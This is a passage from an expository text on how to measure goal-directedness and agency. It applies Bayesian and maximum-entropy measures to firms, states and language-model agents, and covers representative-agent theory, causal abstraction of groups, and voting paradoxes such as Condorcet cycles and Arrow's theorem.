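But suppose the goal model takes five more binary digits to describe, so that it starts at odds of 1 to 2⁵, or 1 to 32. The final odds are 58/32, or about 1.8 to 1, and the goal model ends with a probability of about 0.64. That is hardly decisive, and small changes to the case move it a long way:

| Change to the case | Final probability of the goal model |
|---|---|
| None | 0.64 |
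| Twenty weeks of the same instead of ten | 0.99 |
| A habit model two digits simpler, so that the goal starts at 1 to 128 | 0.31 |
| A better habit model, giving each decision 0.8 | 0.09 |
| One decision to which the goal model had given only 0.1 | 0.17 |

The fourth row matters most for anyone who studies organisations. Any goal seems to predict behaviour well when compared with a weak alternative explanation, so an analyst who wants to show that a firm has a goal must first develop the best explanation of its behaviour that doesn't assume one.

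Empty goals do badly here. If every outcome has the same utility, each of the three options gets a probability of 1/3 in every decision, and the goal falls 357 to 1 behind the habit before any penalty for length. The goal "take exactly these ten decisions" gives each of them a probability of 1. But there are 59,049 such goals, one for each possible ten-week record, and if they split the starting weight equally, this one also ends up 357 to 1 behind.

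A goal that copies a short rule, such as "hold the price every week", avoids this penalty. It is the habit model restated as a goal, the kind of case Armstrong and Mindermann had in mind. The analyst has to exclude it from the list of goals by hand.

### How far a goal beats chance

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, drop the list of devices and compare the goal with random choice instead. They call their measure maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. For a given utility function, they construct a family of imaginary decision-makers that differ only in how strongly the utility governs what they do:

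P_β(act | situation) is proportional to exp(β × expected utility of the act)

When β is 0 the decision-maker picks at random, and as β grows it picks the best act more and more reliably. At each level of success, this is the most random way of behaving that achieves it, so the model assumes as little as possible beyond the goal. For a single decision with n options, the score is

MEG = max over β of E[ log P_β(act | situation) − log(1/n) ]

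E is an average over the system's actual behaviour, and the logarithms are natural. If there are several decisions, we add up the terms for each.

Their example is a mouse with cheese on its left or right, each equally likely. The mouse can tell where the cheese is and moves towards it 80 per cent of the time. Cheese is worth +1 and no cheese −1. The best-fitting β is log 2, at which the imaginary mouse also goes the right way 80 per cent of the time. The average log probability of the real mouse's moves is then 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50. Giving each direction a probability of one half would average −0.69, so MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always finds the cheese has a MEG of 0.69, the maximum with two options, and one that moves at random has a MEG of 0. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also has a MEG of 0.69, because perfect avoidance is no more likely to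 happen by accident than perfect pursuit. A minus sign can be added to mark avoidance.

A constant utility scores zero on this measure because it makes every imaginary decision-maker act at random. A goal also scores zero if it concerns only outcomes the system can't influence. The analyst defines utility over outcomes and excludes the acts themselves, because otherwise a goal could merely copy the system's behaviour, and every deterministic system would get the top score.

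The score also depends on how hard the goal is to achieve. In one experiment, a simulated agent crossed a windy grid beside a cliff. Optimal behaviour scored 37.8 when there was one goal square but only 16.8 when there were three, because more ways of behaving would have done well. So a firm's record will usually support "it wants to stay in business" less strongly than "it wants the highest profit", even when the firm achieves both.

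MEG compares a goal's predictions only with chance, so it can't show that a goal predicts behaviour better than a mechanism does. A thermostat that always switches the right way has two options and makes no mistakes, so it scores 0.69, the same as the perfect mouse, even though its wiring predicts its behaviour just as well. The supermarket's habit could also score well if it happened to be profitable. MEG suits a system whose mechanism nobody can describe, but the comparison with devices is more informative when a decent mechanical account exists.

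A low score is also hard to interpret, because it can mean that the system acts at random or that the analyst measured the wrong outcome. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) raises the related problem of how finely to describe a goal. A mouse may be after this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and in most mazes all three goals lead to the same moves. A firm, too, often makes the same moves whether it is pursuing this year's profit or profit over the next decade. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that such scores measure how well a formal model fits a system, not an objective property of the system. MacDermott and colleagues would probably not object much, since they describe MEG as the evidence that a chosen set of variables provides.

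### One system, many goals and beliefs

In the grid and the maze, the observer specifies the surroundings and infers only the goal. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) lets the system's supposed beliefs vary as well. It pairs the system with an imagined environment, which may be nothing like the real one. An event called success may occur at any step in this environment. A reading of the system's goals and beliefs fits if the system's behaviour would maximise the chance of at least one success there.

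Every system has at least one reading that fits, and usually many. If its behaviour is deterministic, there is a reading that makes that behaviour uniquely optimal. The observer constructs it by assuming the system believes that doing anything else would leave it no chance of success. For example, a supermarket that held its price for ten weeks would be read as believing that changing it by a penny would ruin the business. Random behaviour is never uniquely optimal, because it is a mixture of deterministic behaviours, and if the mixture is optimal then each of those behaviours is too.

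Acting optimally for some goal therefore does not distinguish agents from non-agents. McGregor and colleagues' formal companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), questions whether anyone can, even in principle, separate the two in the way that Orseau and colleagues attempt. There may be no two natural classes to separate. Comparing devices with agents is still useful, provided we read it as testing one list that somebody wrote down against another. McGregor and colleagues doubt that the belief in certain ruin would ever be a useful explanation, but they don't yet have a way to rank one reading above another.

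They also show that if a reading fits now, an updated version of it will fit at the next step. The update follows Bayes' rule, except that the system has to reason as if it has not yet succeeded. Suppose a firm needs one licence to enter a country and is waiting to hear from an office that approves nine applications in ten. If the office said yes, nothing else the firm does matters, so it should plan entirely for the case where the office said no. A rival who saw it preparing a second application could easily infer that it expected to be refused, even though approval was likely. The rule can break down when memory is limited, since a forgetful decision-maker may do best by acting at random.

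### Relative to a frame, or arbitrary?

Abel and colleagues take this dependence on the observer furthest. They start from a definition on which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own acts, has a goal, and adapts what it does to pursue that goal. They argue that each of the four depends on a choice the observer makes first:

- *The boundary.* A stick may count as part of the person who is using it or as part of the surroundings.
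- *The source of action.* Whether an act starts inside the system depends on which causes the observer includes in the model.
- *The goal.* A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees perfectly fits the goal of setting it to 20, so the observer needs some standard for which goals are meaningful.
- *Adaptation.* Behaviour that varies with the situation can count as adaptive, or as one fixed rule that never changes.

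Together the four choices make up a frame of reference, and Abel and colleagues conclude that any measurement of agency is relative to such a frame. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a formal proof to later work.

They also make the stronger claim that the choices are arbitrary. But a measure can be relative without being arbitrary. A passenger walking through a train has one speed relative to the carriage and another relative to the track, and the choice of frame fixes the speed. A measure of agency would be arbitrary if its score changed while the system, the question and the predictions stayed the same. MacDermott and colleagues describe two such faults in earlier approaches, both of which MEG corrects. One earlier method finds an agent in one diagram of the mouse but not in another, although the diagrams describe essentially the same causes. And if a utility function is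 put directly into an older formula, doubling every utility makes the mouse look more goal-directed.

Moving a firm's boundary is different because it changes the question being asked. If the analyst counts the contractors as part of the firm, there are more acts to predict. The choice of priors lies somewhere in between. In the milk case, the goal had a probability of 0.64 after ten weeks if it started at odds of 1 to 32, and 0.31 if it started at 1 to 128. After twenty weeks the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.96, so two analysts who began far apart would nearly agree.

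Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, reach a similar position from control theory. They prove that whenever a system keeps something within a chosen range, an observer can interpret the system as having beliefs about its surroundings and updating them, although the beliefs may be trivial. The observer supplies the range and the interpretation, but Virgo and colleagues hold that the choice "is not arbitrary" because the patterns that make the interpretation possible are in the system. Abel and colleagues suggest that predictive power could help in choosing between frames.

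I think this argument limits the idea of degrees of agency but doesn't refute it. An analyst can say that a firm scores higher than a mob in a stated frame, and someone else can check it. A score of 0.19 for a mouse can't be compared with 0.64 for a supermarket, because the two scores come from different frames and are on different scales.

### What a record of behaviour leaves out

A system can want something and be bad at getting it. *Agents and Devices* allows for this with its error rate, but a system that fails for lack of ability makes the same mistakes repeatedly. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) therefore compares what a system achieves with what it could have achieved by using its abilities fully. A score of 1 means it used them fully, 0 means it did no better than chance, and a negative score means it did worse than chance. This seems the fairer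 test for a poor state, since a government with few tax inspectors may collect little tax even when it is trying as hard as it can. But the analyst has to measure the abilities separately, and *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) warns that outside constraints can hide what a system can do.

An agent that reliably reaches its goal may also be drawn to something else. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model navigate grids to a goal square. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference to how well it did, which suggests that it was responding to the task and not to quirks of the layout. When they added a key that opened nothing, the model still reached the goal in 98.9 per cent of runs, but it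 picked up the key in 17 per cent of them, and three quarters of its wrong moves were towards the key. A firm that keeps pursuing market share after doing so has stopped being profitable might show the same pattern. Arghal and colleagues also found inside the model a rough map of its own position and the goal's, and its moves were broadly consistent with that map. An analyst could try something similar with a firm's forecasts and minutes.

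The most serious limit is that knowing an agent's goal may not be enough to predict what it will do in new situations. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, describe an AI system that chooses between two treatments and has learned exactly how patients respond to each. They construct two causal models that the system might have learned, both of which fit everything anyone has observed. If another drug then fixes every patient's blood pressure at one level, the first model predicts that the first treatment will succeed in 20 per cent of cases and the second in 80 per cent. The other model predicts 80 per cent for the first treatment and 40 per cent for the second. The system would therefore make opposite choices under the two models while pursuing the same goal, and no amount of past behaviour shows which model it has learned. Bellot and colleagues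 prove that past behaviour can sometimes rule out certain choices after such a change, but often it can't identify a single one. Similarly, a state's conduct in peacetime may not be enough to predict what it would do under a blockade.

### Before measuring a firm or a state

All of these tests used small grids or well-defined tasks, where someone had already settled what the system was and what it could do. For a firm or a state, the analyst has to settle this first, starting with what to include in the system. Suppose a central bank raises interest rates while the finance ministry cuts taxes. If the analyst includes both, the state is pushing demand down and up at once, and no goal concerning demand will predict its behaviour well. If the analyst leaves out the bank, the ministry may look purposeful.

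The analyst then needs a list of the options the agent actually had. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) warns that a system with only one option can look active while controlling nothing, and that a schedule imposed from outside can be mistaken for choice. If the law fixes the milk price but the analyst lists three options anyway, the supermarket can score up to log 3 (about 1.1) on MEG every week by obeying the law, when the correct score is zero. The list is harder to draw up for states, because a treaty that a government could never get through parliament wasn't an option, and outsiders may not know that.

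The other requirement is repeated observations. Suppose the goal model gives each observed decision a probability of 0.9, the mechanism model gives it 0.6, and the starting odds are 1 to 32 against the goal model. The goal model then needs sixteen decisions to reach a probability of 0.95. If it gives each decision only 0.7, it needs forty-two. The decisions must also be separate. If one meeting set the milk price for all ten weeks, the analyst has one observation, not ten. Computing MEG requires more than a record, because someone must be able to try different ways of behaving in the same environment and see what follows. Nobody can do this with a real state, and if researchers use simulated countries instead, the score applies only to the simulation.

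Rivals also make the measurement harder. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that MEG treats everything around the agent as a background with fixed probabilities. They imagine two mice after the same cheese, each watching the other. A mouse that moves away from the cheese may be bluffing or may have a poor sense of smell. A shop with hundreds of small competitors can perhaps treat them as background, but two airlines on one route or two states in a border dispute can't treat each other that way.

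A supermarket's prices come close to meeting all these requirements, but a state's decisions about war don't, because no government faces sixteen comparable crises. Votes at the United Nations would be easier to study, because the voter is clearly defined, the options are yes, no and abstain, and there are dozens of votes a year. But a goal that predicts those votes may be little help in predicting what the same state would do in a war.

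## Testing whether one decision-maker can stand in for many members

A country casts one vote at the United Nations and a supermarket posts one price for milk, though many people may have helped make each decision. If a single imaginary decision-maker would always make the same choices as the group, a modeller can leave the individual members out of the model. Otherwise, a goal that fits the group's past choices may fail to predict later ones when something changes among the members.

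Economists have studied this question mostly for consumers. A model with one buyer, called a representative agent, is far easier to solve than a model with millions of households. The idea goes back to Alfred Marshall, who used a "representative firm" to describe the supply curve of an industry whose firms differed, as Hartley (1996) recounts in *Retrospectives*. Critics objected that the representative firm ignored important differences and couldn't account for economic growth, which led economists to abandon it for a time. Hartley argues that the same criticisms apply to its modern successors.

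### When a population buys like one consumer

Suppose Ann grows coffee, Ben keeps cows, and both spend all their money on milky coffee. Ann mixes two litres of coffee with each litre of milk, and Ben mixes one litre of coffee with every two litres of milk. Coffee costs 1 a litre and milk costs 2. Ann pays 4 for a mix containing two litres of coffee, so she buys half a litre of coffee with each unit of her income. Ben pays 5 for a mix containing one litre of coffee, so he buys a fifth of a litre with each unit of his.

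An Engel curve shows how much of a good someone buys at each level of income when prices stay the same. Ann's and Ben's Engel curves for coffee are straight lines with slopes of 0.5 and 0.2. If Ben gives Ann 10, she buys 5 more litres of coffee and he buys 2 fewer. Together they buy 3 litres more, although prices and their total income haven't changed. A single consumer with that total income would have had no reason to buy more.

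The economist W. M. Gorman worked out when this can't happen. Total demand depends only on prices and total income if and only if everyone's Engel curves are straight lines with a common slope, as Cherchye, Crawford and colleagues (2015) summarise the result. For one good, with xᵢ for the amount person i buys and mᵢ for that person's income, the condition is

xᵢ = aᵢ + b·mᵢ

Adding everyone up gives

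X = (a₁ + a₂ + …) + b·M

where X is total demand and M is total income. Both a and b can depend on prices, but b has to be the same for everyone. The fixed amounts aᵢ may differ, so Ben could put out a litre of milk for a cat whatever he earned.

The condition is very strict. A rich household and a poor one would have to divide an extra 100 in the same way among food, rent and holidays, and studies of household spending have consistently found that they don't. Where the condition holds, the representative consumer can also legitimately be used to judge people's welfare.

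Kirman (1992), in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?*, mentions another special case, in which each person buys goods in proportions that don't change with income and receives a fixed share of total income. Ann and Ben meet the first condition but not the second, because each earns a living from one of the goods and any change in relative prices changes their shares.

### When it buys like no consumer at all

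Suppose Ann has 20 litres of coffee to sell and Ben has 20 litres of milk. The table shows what they would want to buy at two sets of prices.

| | Coffee costs 1, milk costs 2 | Coffee costs 2, milk costs 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ann's income | 20 | 40 |
| Ann's demand | 10 coffee, 5 milk | 16 coffee, 8 milk |
| Ben's income | 40 | 20 |
| Ben's demand | 8 coffee, 16 milk | 5 coffee, 10 milk |
| Demand together | 18 coffee, 21 milk | 21 coffee, 18 milk |

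Ann and Ben each behave sensibly, but together they want more coffee when it is expensive, because the high price makes Ann richer and she is the one who likes strong coffee.

No single consumer would choose like this. The pair spend 60 at the first prices, when the second bundle would have cost 57, and 60 at the second prices, when the first bundle would have cost 57. So at each set of prices, they turn down a cheaper bundle that they choose at the other prices. The pair therefore break the weak axiom of revealed preference, which rules this out, even though Ann and Ben each obey it.

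The pair's market is also unstable. If both drinks cost the same, Ann and Ben together want exactly the 20 litres of each that they have. But if coffee becomes slightly more expensive than milk, they want more than 20 litres of coffee, which pushes its price up further. A modeller who replaced them with one textbook consumer would have ruled out this instability by assumption.

In the 1970s Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu showed how general the problem is. Their results concern excess demand, which is the amount people want of each good minus the amount they already have. Under mild conditions, three properties of an individual's excess demand carry over to the total:

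- It changes continuously with prices.
- Only relative prices matter, so doubling every price changes nothing.
- Its value at current prices adds up to zero, because people spend exactly what they have.

Debreu's 1974 theorem shows that no other property has to carry over from the individuals to the group. For any function with these three properties and any minimum price above zero, one can construct a population of ordinary consumers whose total excess demand matches the function at all prices above that minimum. A modeller can therefore infer very little about the group from the fact that every member maximises utility.

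Kirman and Koch proved in 1986 that the problem remains even when everyone has the same preferences and almost the same income.

The theorems show only that badly behaved populations are possible. Kirman also describes results in which differences between people make total demand better behaved. Werner Hildenbrand showed that if each higher income class contains fewer people than the one below, total demand for a good falls when its price rises, which isn't always true of an individual's demand. Real incomes aren't distributed quite like that, though Hildenbrand later gave a more realistic argument. In an example by Jean-Michel Grandmont, sufficiently varied tastes produce well-behaved total demand even if consumers maximise nothing and only stay within their budgets. A model of one rational buyer might then predict total demand well even though it describes no one in the population.

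Some economists want a representative who has the same kind of preferences as the people represented. If everyone values the future less than the present, but by different amounts, the representative might be one person with an intermediate rate. Jackson and Yariv, in *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*, find that this imposes strong restrictions on individual utility. It must be linear in what each person receives, so that a tenth loaf of bread is worth as much as the first, and additively separable in whatever parameter distinguishes people, such as patience or risk aversion.

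### Kirman's case for burying the representative

Kirman concludes that the representative agent "deserves a decent burial". His objections apply even to a representative whose choices match everything the population has done so far, because a new policy may affect only some members of the population. He cites a study by Kupiec and Sharpe of margin requirements, which limit how much investors can borrow to buy shares. These limits constrain only some investors. After the requirements change, a different representative fits the market, so predicting share prices from the original one's reaction is misleading. Someone modelling a state under sanctions could make the same mistake if the sanctions hurt one industry and spare the rest.

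A representative can also disagree with everyone it represents. Michael Jerison constructed an example with two people who receive fixed shares of total income. Their representative buys exactly what they buy in total, but ranks two situations in the opposite order from both of them. A government that used the representative's preferences to choose a policy could make both people worse off. Gorman's condition rules this out.

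When a representative-agent model doesn't fit the data, the failure is also hard to interpret, because the theory of how individuals behave may be wrong, or the population may not behave like one individual. Kirman cites American consumers, whose total spending reacts less to changes in income than one forward-looking consumer's would. Some economists responded by giving the representative consumer a horizon of a hundred years or a complicated theory of income. Richard Clarida obtained similarly smooth total spending from simple savers who differed only in age.

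### Replacing a group inside a causal model

The margin requirements show that a good stand-in has to respond to changes as the group would. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) builds a general test around this condition for any group whose members a modeller can describe as players in a game.

The test starts with a causal game, which is a diagram of what affects what. Some of its variables are the players' decisions, others depend on chance, and some or all of them determine the players' utilities. Each variable has a mechanism, the rule that sets its value. A decision's mechanism is the player's strategy, which can depend on the payoffs and the other players' strategies.

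Suppose a couple are choosing between the opera and a football match. If they go together, one gets 2 from the opera and 1 from the football, and the other gets the reverse. If they go to different places, both get 0. A solution of the game is a set of mutually consistent mechanisms. If each player makes the best response to the other, the solutions are the Nash equilibria, in which neither gains by changing only their own choice. This game has three equilibria: both go to the opera, both go to the football, or each independently picks their own favourite with probability two thirds.

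A second, simpler model can replace the game if it is a causal abstraction, meaning that it gives the same answers, including answers about interventions. The modeller first decides which detailed variables each simple variable stands for, how their values translate, and how a change to the detailed mechanisms translates into a change to the simple ones. There are then two ways to predict what a change will do:

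1. Make the change in the detailed model, solve it, and translate the results.
2. Translate the change, make it in the simple model, and solve that.

The simple model passes if both ways give the same probabilities for every change that has a translation. In symbols,

P(τ(V) after y) = P(V\* after ω(y))

Here V stands for the detailed variables, V\* for the simple ones and y for the change, while τ translates values and ω translates changes. The condition must also hold if nobody changes anything.

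The test also needs a definition of an agent. For Jørgensen and colleagues, a decision belongs to an agent with a given utility function if its strategy is a best response in every possible situation. A constant utility would make anything an agent, which is the problem of empty goals again. They therefore call an agent non-trivial only if, given the same information, it acts differently in at least two situations. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the idea with a rock that happens to be the ideal size for blocking a pipe. The rock isn't an agent, because it would not change its size if the pipe were wider.

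The main worked example is a type of learning program with two parts. A "critic" predicts how much reward each action will bring, and its objective is to make accurate predictions. An "actor" picks the action with the highest predicted reward. Neither part has the objective of maximising reward, but together they behave as if they did.

Suppose the first action leads to a good state with probability 0.2 and the second with probability 0.7. The good state brings a reward with probability 0.9 and the bad state with probability 0.1. The critic then predicts 0.26 for the first action and 0.66 for the second, so the actor picks the second. If someone swaps the two reward probabilities, the predictions become 0.74 and 0.34, and the actor picks the first. A single reward-maximising agent would make the same two choices, and Jørgensen and colleagues prove that it is a valid replacement for the actor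 and critic. A firm could work the same way, with forecasters paid for accuracy and a sales director who follows the forecasts. The equivalence depends on good forecasts, because a firm whose forecasters are slow to notice a change in the market will not respond as a single profit-maximiser would.

### A shared goal is not enough

A single decision-maker can't always stand in for a group, even when its members want exactly the same thing. Jørgensen and colleagues give an example in which two coworkers each choose between an old messaging program and a new one. Each gets 2 if both use the new one, 1 if both use the old one, and 0 if they choose different programs. One person choosing for both would pick the new program. The two coworkers could do that, but they could also stay with the old one for ever, because neither gains by switching alone. The replacement fails because the game between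 the coworkers has two solutions, while the model with one decision-maker has only one.

If each colleague instead expects the other to adapt to their choice, both pick the new program, and one decision-maker can stand in for them. So whether a group passes the test can depend on how its members reason about each other as well as on what they want. Departments with the same stated objective may behave quite unlike a single agent if each takes the others' habits as fixed.

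Jørgensen and colleagues also prove a result that rules out agency at the higher level. It assumes that the simple model is a valid abstraction of the detailed one, and that any setting of the simple model's mechanisms corresponds to some change in the detailed model. A group's decision then can't belong to a non-trivial agent if two further conditions hold:

- Each member follows a fixed rule that would stay the same whatever happened to the other mechanisms.
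- The simple model keeps all the distinctions in the information on which the group acts.

The proof compares any two situations that differ in the mechanisms outside the group. The members follow the same rules in both, so they act the same way on the same information. The simple model has to match the detailed one, so the group's decision rule in the simple model can't change either. But a non-trivial agent's behaviour has to differ between at least two situations, so the group can't be a non-trivial agent in the simple model.

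The simple model must include the information that members act on, because otherwise a change in that information can look like a change in policy. Suppose border officers always admit travellers who have a visa and refuse those who don't. If the model records only that a traveller arrived, and more travellers begin to carry visas, the country will seem to have relaxed its policy, even though the officers are following the same rule.

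A fixed rule can still respond to its inputs, as the officers' rule does. For the theorem to apply, the members must also be unable to revise their rules, which is plausible for simple devices but rarely for people over any length of time. The theorem will therefore seldom settle whether a firm or a state is an agent. It also works in only one direction, because members who do adapt may still not form an agent.

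### Five countries and a thousand citizens

Jørgensen and colleagues applied the test to simulated countries that vote on how much to pollute. There were five countries with 99 to 412 citizens each, 1,000 in total. A citizen's utility was

U = aq − bq² − dQ²

where q is the country's own pollution and Q is the world total. The number a measures how much the citizen gains from polluting activity, b how quickly the gains run out, and d how much the citizen minds pollution in the world as a whole. All three varied from citizen to citizen. The experimenters then lowered a by different amounts for different people, as a tax or a campaign might.

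In the detailed model, all 1,000 citizens are players. The simple model has only five, one for each country, with a utility function of the same form and its own A, B and D. In equilibrium each country pollutes

q = A/(2B) − (D/B)·Q

so it cuts back when the world total rises. Suppose, for example, that there are just two countries, each with A/B = 10 and D/B = 0.5. Each pollutes 2.5. A campaign in the first country lowers its A/B to 8, and its pollution falls to 1.75. Pollution in the second country rises to 2.75, although nobody there has changed their mind, because the world total is now lower.

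The test is whether five such countries would react as the 1,000 citizens do. The experimenters measured how strongly each country responds to the world total by changing preferences only in the other countries. They then trained a neural network to turn the list of changes to citizens' preferences into five new values of A/B. They used 1,000 sets of changes for training and 500 others for testing, and compared the results with a baseline forecast that pollution would not change. Each error below is the average gap between predicted and actual pollution, added up over the five countries.

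| How each country decides | Error of the five-agent model | Error of the baseline | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
| Median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% |

Under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, citizens report their utility functions and the country chooses the level with the highest total utility. Payments give citizens a reason to report honestly. In the standard version, a citizen whose report changes the outcome pays an amount equal to the total utility everyone else loses from the change. Suppose two citizens value a low level at 3 and 4, and a third values a high level at 9. The high level wins by 9 to 7, and the third citizen pays 7. She would gain nothing by exaggerating, and if she reported less than 7, she would avoid the payment but lose an outcome worth 9 to her.

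A country that decides in this way acts exactly as one agent, because the sum of its citizens' utilities has the same form as each citizen's utility, just as the sum of Gorman's straight lines is another straight line. The five-agent model is therefore a perfect abstraction here, and the remaining error of 0.062 comes from estimation. Jørgensen and colleagues admit that no real country votes like this and use the example as a simple reference case.

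With median voting, each citizen has a preferred level given what the other countries do, and the country adopts the median of these levels. Nobody has found a utility function that exactly describes such a country, and a campaign may change which citizen is the median voter. A utility function probably still works as an approximation because, among a hundred or more voters, the new median voter wants nearly the same level as the old one.

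Under the random dictator mechanism, each country draws one citizen by lot and follows that citizen's preferences. The neural network is given everyone's preferences but not the result of the draw, so the same input can lead to very different levels of pollution. The baseline's error is nearly four times as large as under the other mechanisms, which suggests that the draw matters much more than the campaigns. The experimenters made the task easier by supplying an estimate of how the countries respond to the world total, but the five-agent model still did slightly worse than assuming that nothing would change.

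That failure comes from trying to infer each country's preferences from its citizens' preferences without knowing who is in charge. After the draw, each country has exactly one decision-maker with stable preferences, so it is hard to think of a more unified state. An analyst who knew the five dictators could model the countries well. Similarly, a state ruled by one person might look erratic to someone who studies public opinion, even if it looks quite consistent to someone who studies the ruler.

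### How much the errors prove

Jørgensen and colleagues call the simulation a proof of concept and say they chose simplicity over realism. The citizens all respond optimally to one another, and their preferences are independent random draws, so there are no parties, regions or lobbies. Nobody has run the same test on a real country. That would require many separate changes in public preferences and a record of what the government did after each one.

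The model also assumes that a country's utility function has the same quadratic form as its citizens'. This form suits the mechanism that adds up the citizens' utilities, but a country with another kind of utility function could do badly in this test and still be an agent. The model further assumes that campaigns change only A/B. This is provably true for Vickrey–Clarke–Groves voting, but for the median vote the only evidence is the low error.

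The score also depends on which changes the experimenters chose. All of them reduced the benefits of polluting, by at most 0.1 from starting values between 0.35 and 0.65. None changed how much citizens mind pollution in the world, although doing so would also have altered D/B. Under Vickrey–Clarke–Groves voting, halving every change would have halved the baseline's error, so an error of 0.062 would have counted as a 90 per cent improvement instead of 95.

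The baseline is also easy to beat, like the weaker habit model in the milk example. A stronger test would compare the five-agent model with a network trained to predict pollution directly from the citizens' preferences, without assuming that countries are agents. If the network predicted pollution equally well on the same data, the low errors would show that pollution is predictable, but not that it helps to think of the countries as wanting something. The five-agent model might still be more useful for questions the data don't cover, such as how one country would react if another adopted a fixed limit.

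### Two players and two coins

A group can also fail to be an agent even when each of its members is one. *Hierarchical Agency*, by the researcher Jan Kulveit, calls for a theory of agents composed of other agents. A review comment on the post, probably by Vanessa Kosoy, offers a very small model in response. In this model, an observer can interpret a decision as intended if some combination of beliefs and a utility function makes it the only best choice. A constant utility function never works, because it makes all choices tie. The beliefs may include that the rest of the world will react differently to different decisions.

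Two players each choose heads, tails or a coin flip, and the outcome is the pair of faces that results. Suppose both flip a coin. An observer can interpret the first player as trying to match the other's face while believing that the other will show tails if she chooses heads, and heads if she chooses tails. She then expects never to win by choosing heads or tails, and to win half the time by flipping, so flipping is her single best choice. The observer can likewise interpret the second player as trying to show a different face from the first, while believing that the first will match any predictable choice.

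No such interpretation exists for the pair. Their two coins produce heads–heads, heads–tails, tails–heads and tails–tails with probability one quarter each, so the expected utility is

¼·u(HH) + ¼·u(HT) + ¼·u(TH) + ¼·u(TT)

Flipping two coins gives the pair an average of the four outcomes' utilities, and an average can't be greater than its largest term. Whatever utilities the observer tries, the pair could do at least as well by choosing the best outcome, so flipping is never their only best choice. But if both players choose heads, the observer can say that the pair wanted heads–heads.

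A striker and a goalkeeper at a penalty kick are in a similar position. Each has good reason to be unpredictable, but it would be odd to say that the pair wants a random combination of directions.

The result depends on nobody outside the pair being involved. If a third person were trying to guess the two faces, the pair could have a reason to flip coins together, and the observer could interpret them as intending it. The comment describes the model as extremely simplistic. The model covers a single decision and assumes that everyone knows how decisions and circumstances produce outcomes. Even so, it gives a modeller a reason to check the members and the group separately.

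## Checking whether a group's judgements and choices are consistent

The committee whose preferences for a new office ran in a circle, from Lisbon to Madrid to Paris and back to Lisbon, need not have had a single confused person on it. Three members with these rankings are enough:

| | First choice | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | Lisbon | Madrid | Paris |
| Omar | Madrid | Paris | Lisbon |
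| Clara | Paris | Lisbon | Madrid |

Ruth and Clara prefer Lisbon to Madrid, Ruth and Omar prefer Madrid to Paris, and Omar and Clara prefer Paris to Lisbon. Each vote is two to one, and the majority preferences form a cycle. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785.

The winning city depends on the order of the votes. If the committee starts with Lisbon against Madrid, Lisbon wins and then loses to Paris. If it starts with Madrid against Paris, it chooses Lisbon, and if it starts with Paris against Lisbon, it chooses Madrid. A chair who knows the rankings can make any of the three cities win by introducing it last. Someone who saw only the results of three such meetings would think the committee kept changing its mind, even though no member's ranking had changed.

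Cycles need not be common. If each of three voters is equally likely to hold any of the six possible rankings, 12 of the 216 combinations produce a cycle, or 5.6 per cent. With a very large electorate the figure is just under 9 per cent. Real rankings are rarely random, and sometimes their pattern makes cycles impossible. Suppose the options are small, medium and large budgets, and each voter likes a budget less the further it is from their ideal in either direction. An odd number of voters then can't produce a cycle, because the median voter's favourite beats every alternative.

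### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow asked in 1951 whether some rule other than majority voting could always turn individual rankings into a sensible group ranking. He set five conditions:

- *Universal domain.* The rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- *Collective rationality.* The group's ranking covers all the options and contains no cycles.
- *Pareto.* If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
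- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives.* How the group ranks two options depends only on how its members rank those two.
- *Non-dictatorship.* No member's preferences automatically become the group's, whatever the others think.

Arrow proved that with two or more voters and at least three options, no rule meets all five conditions. Majority voting fails on collective rationality. A points system avoids cycles but fails on independence. Suppose five people each give two points to their first choice and one to their second. Three of them rank the cities Lisbon, Madrid, Paris, and the other two rank them Madrid, Paris, Lisbon. Madrid wins with 7 points to Lisbon's 6. Then rents rise in Paris, and the two people who ranked it second now rank it last. Lisbon now wins by 8 points to 7, though nobody has changed their ranking of Lisbon against Madrid.

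Any rule with the other four properties gives inconsistent results for some combination of members' rankings. A particular group may never contain that combination, so the theorem does not mean that groups are usually inconsistent. It also applies only to rules that use rankings alone. It does not apply to the simulated countries that added up their citizens' utilities, because they used information about how strongly people felt, which brings its own difficulties.

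### Three judges and a contract

A group agent needs beliefs as well as preferences, and majority voting can make its beliefs inconsistent too. Suppose three judges have to decide whether a defendant owes damages for breach of contract. Under the law, damages are due if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it.

| | Was the contract valid? | Did the defendant break it? | Are damages due? |
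|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Even when every judge on a court applies the law correctly, different majorities can find that a contract was valid, that the defendant broke it, and that no damages are due. The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager identified this problem in courts. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit 2002) calls it the discursive dilemma and argues that it can affect any group with views on connected questions, such as a promotions committee or a political party.

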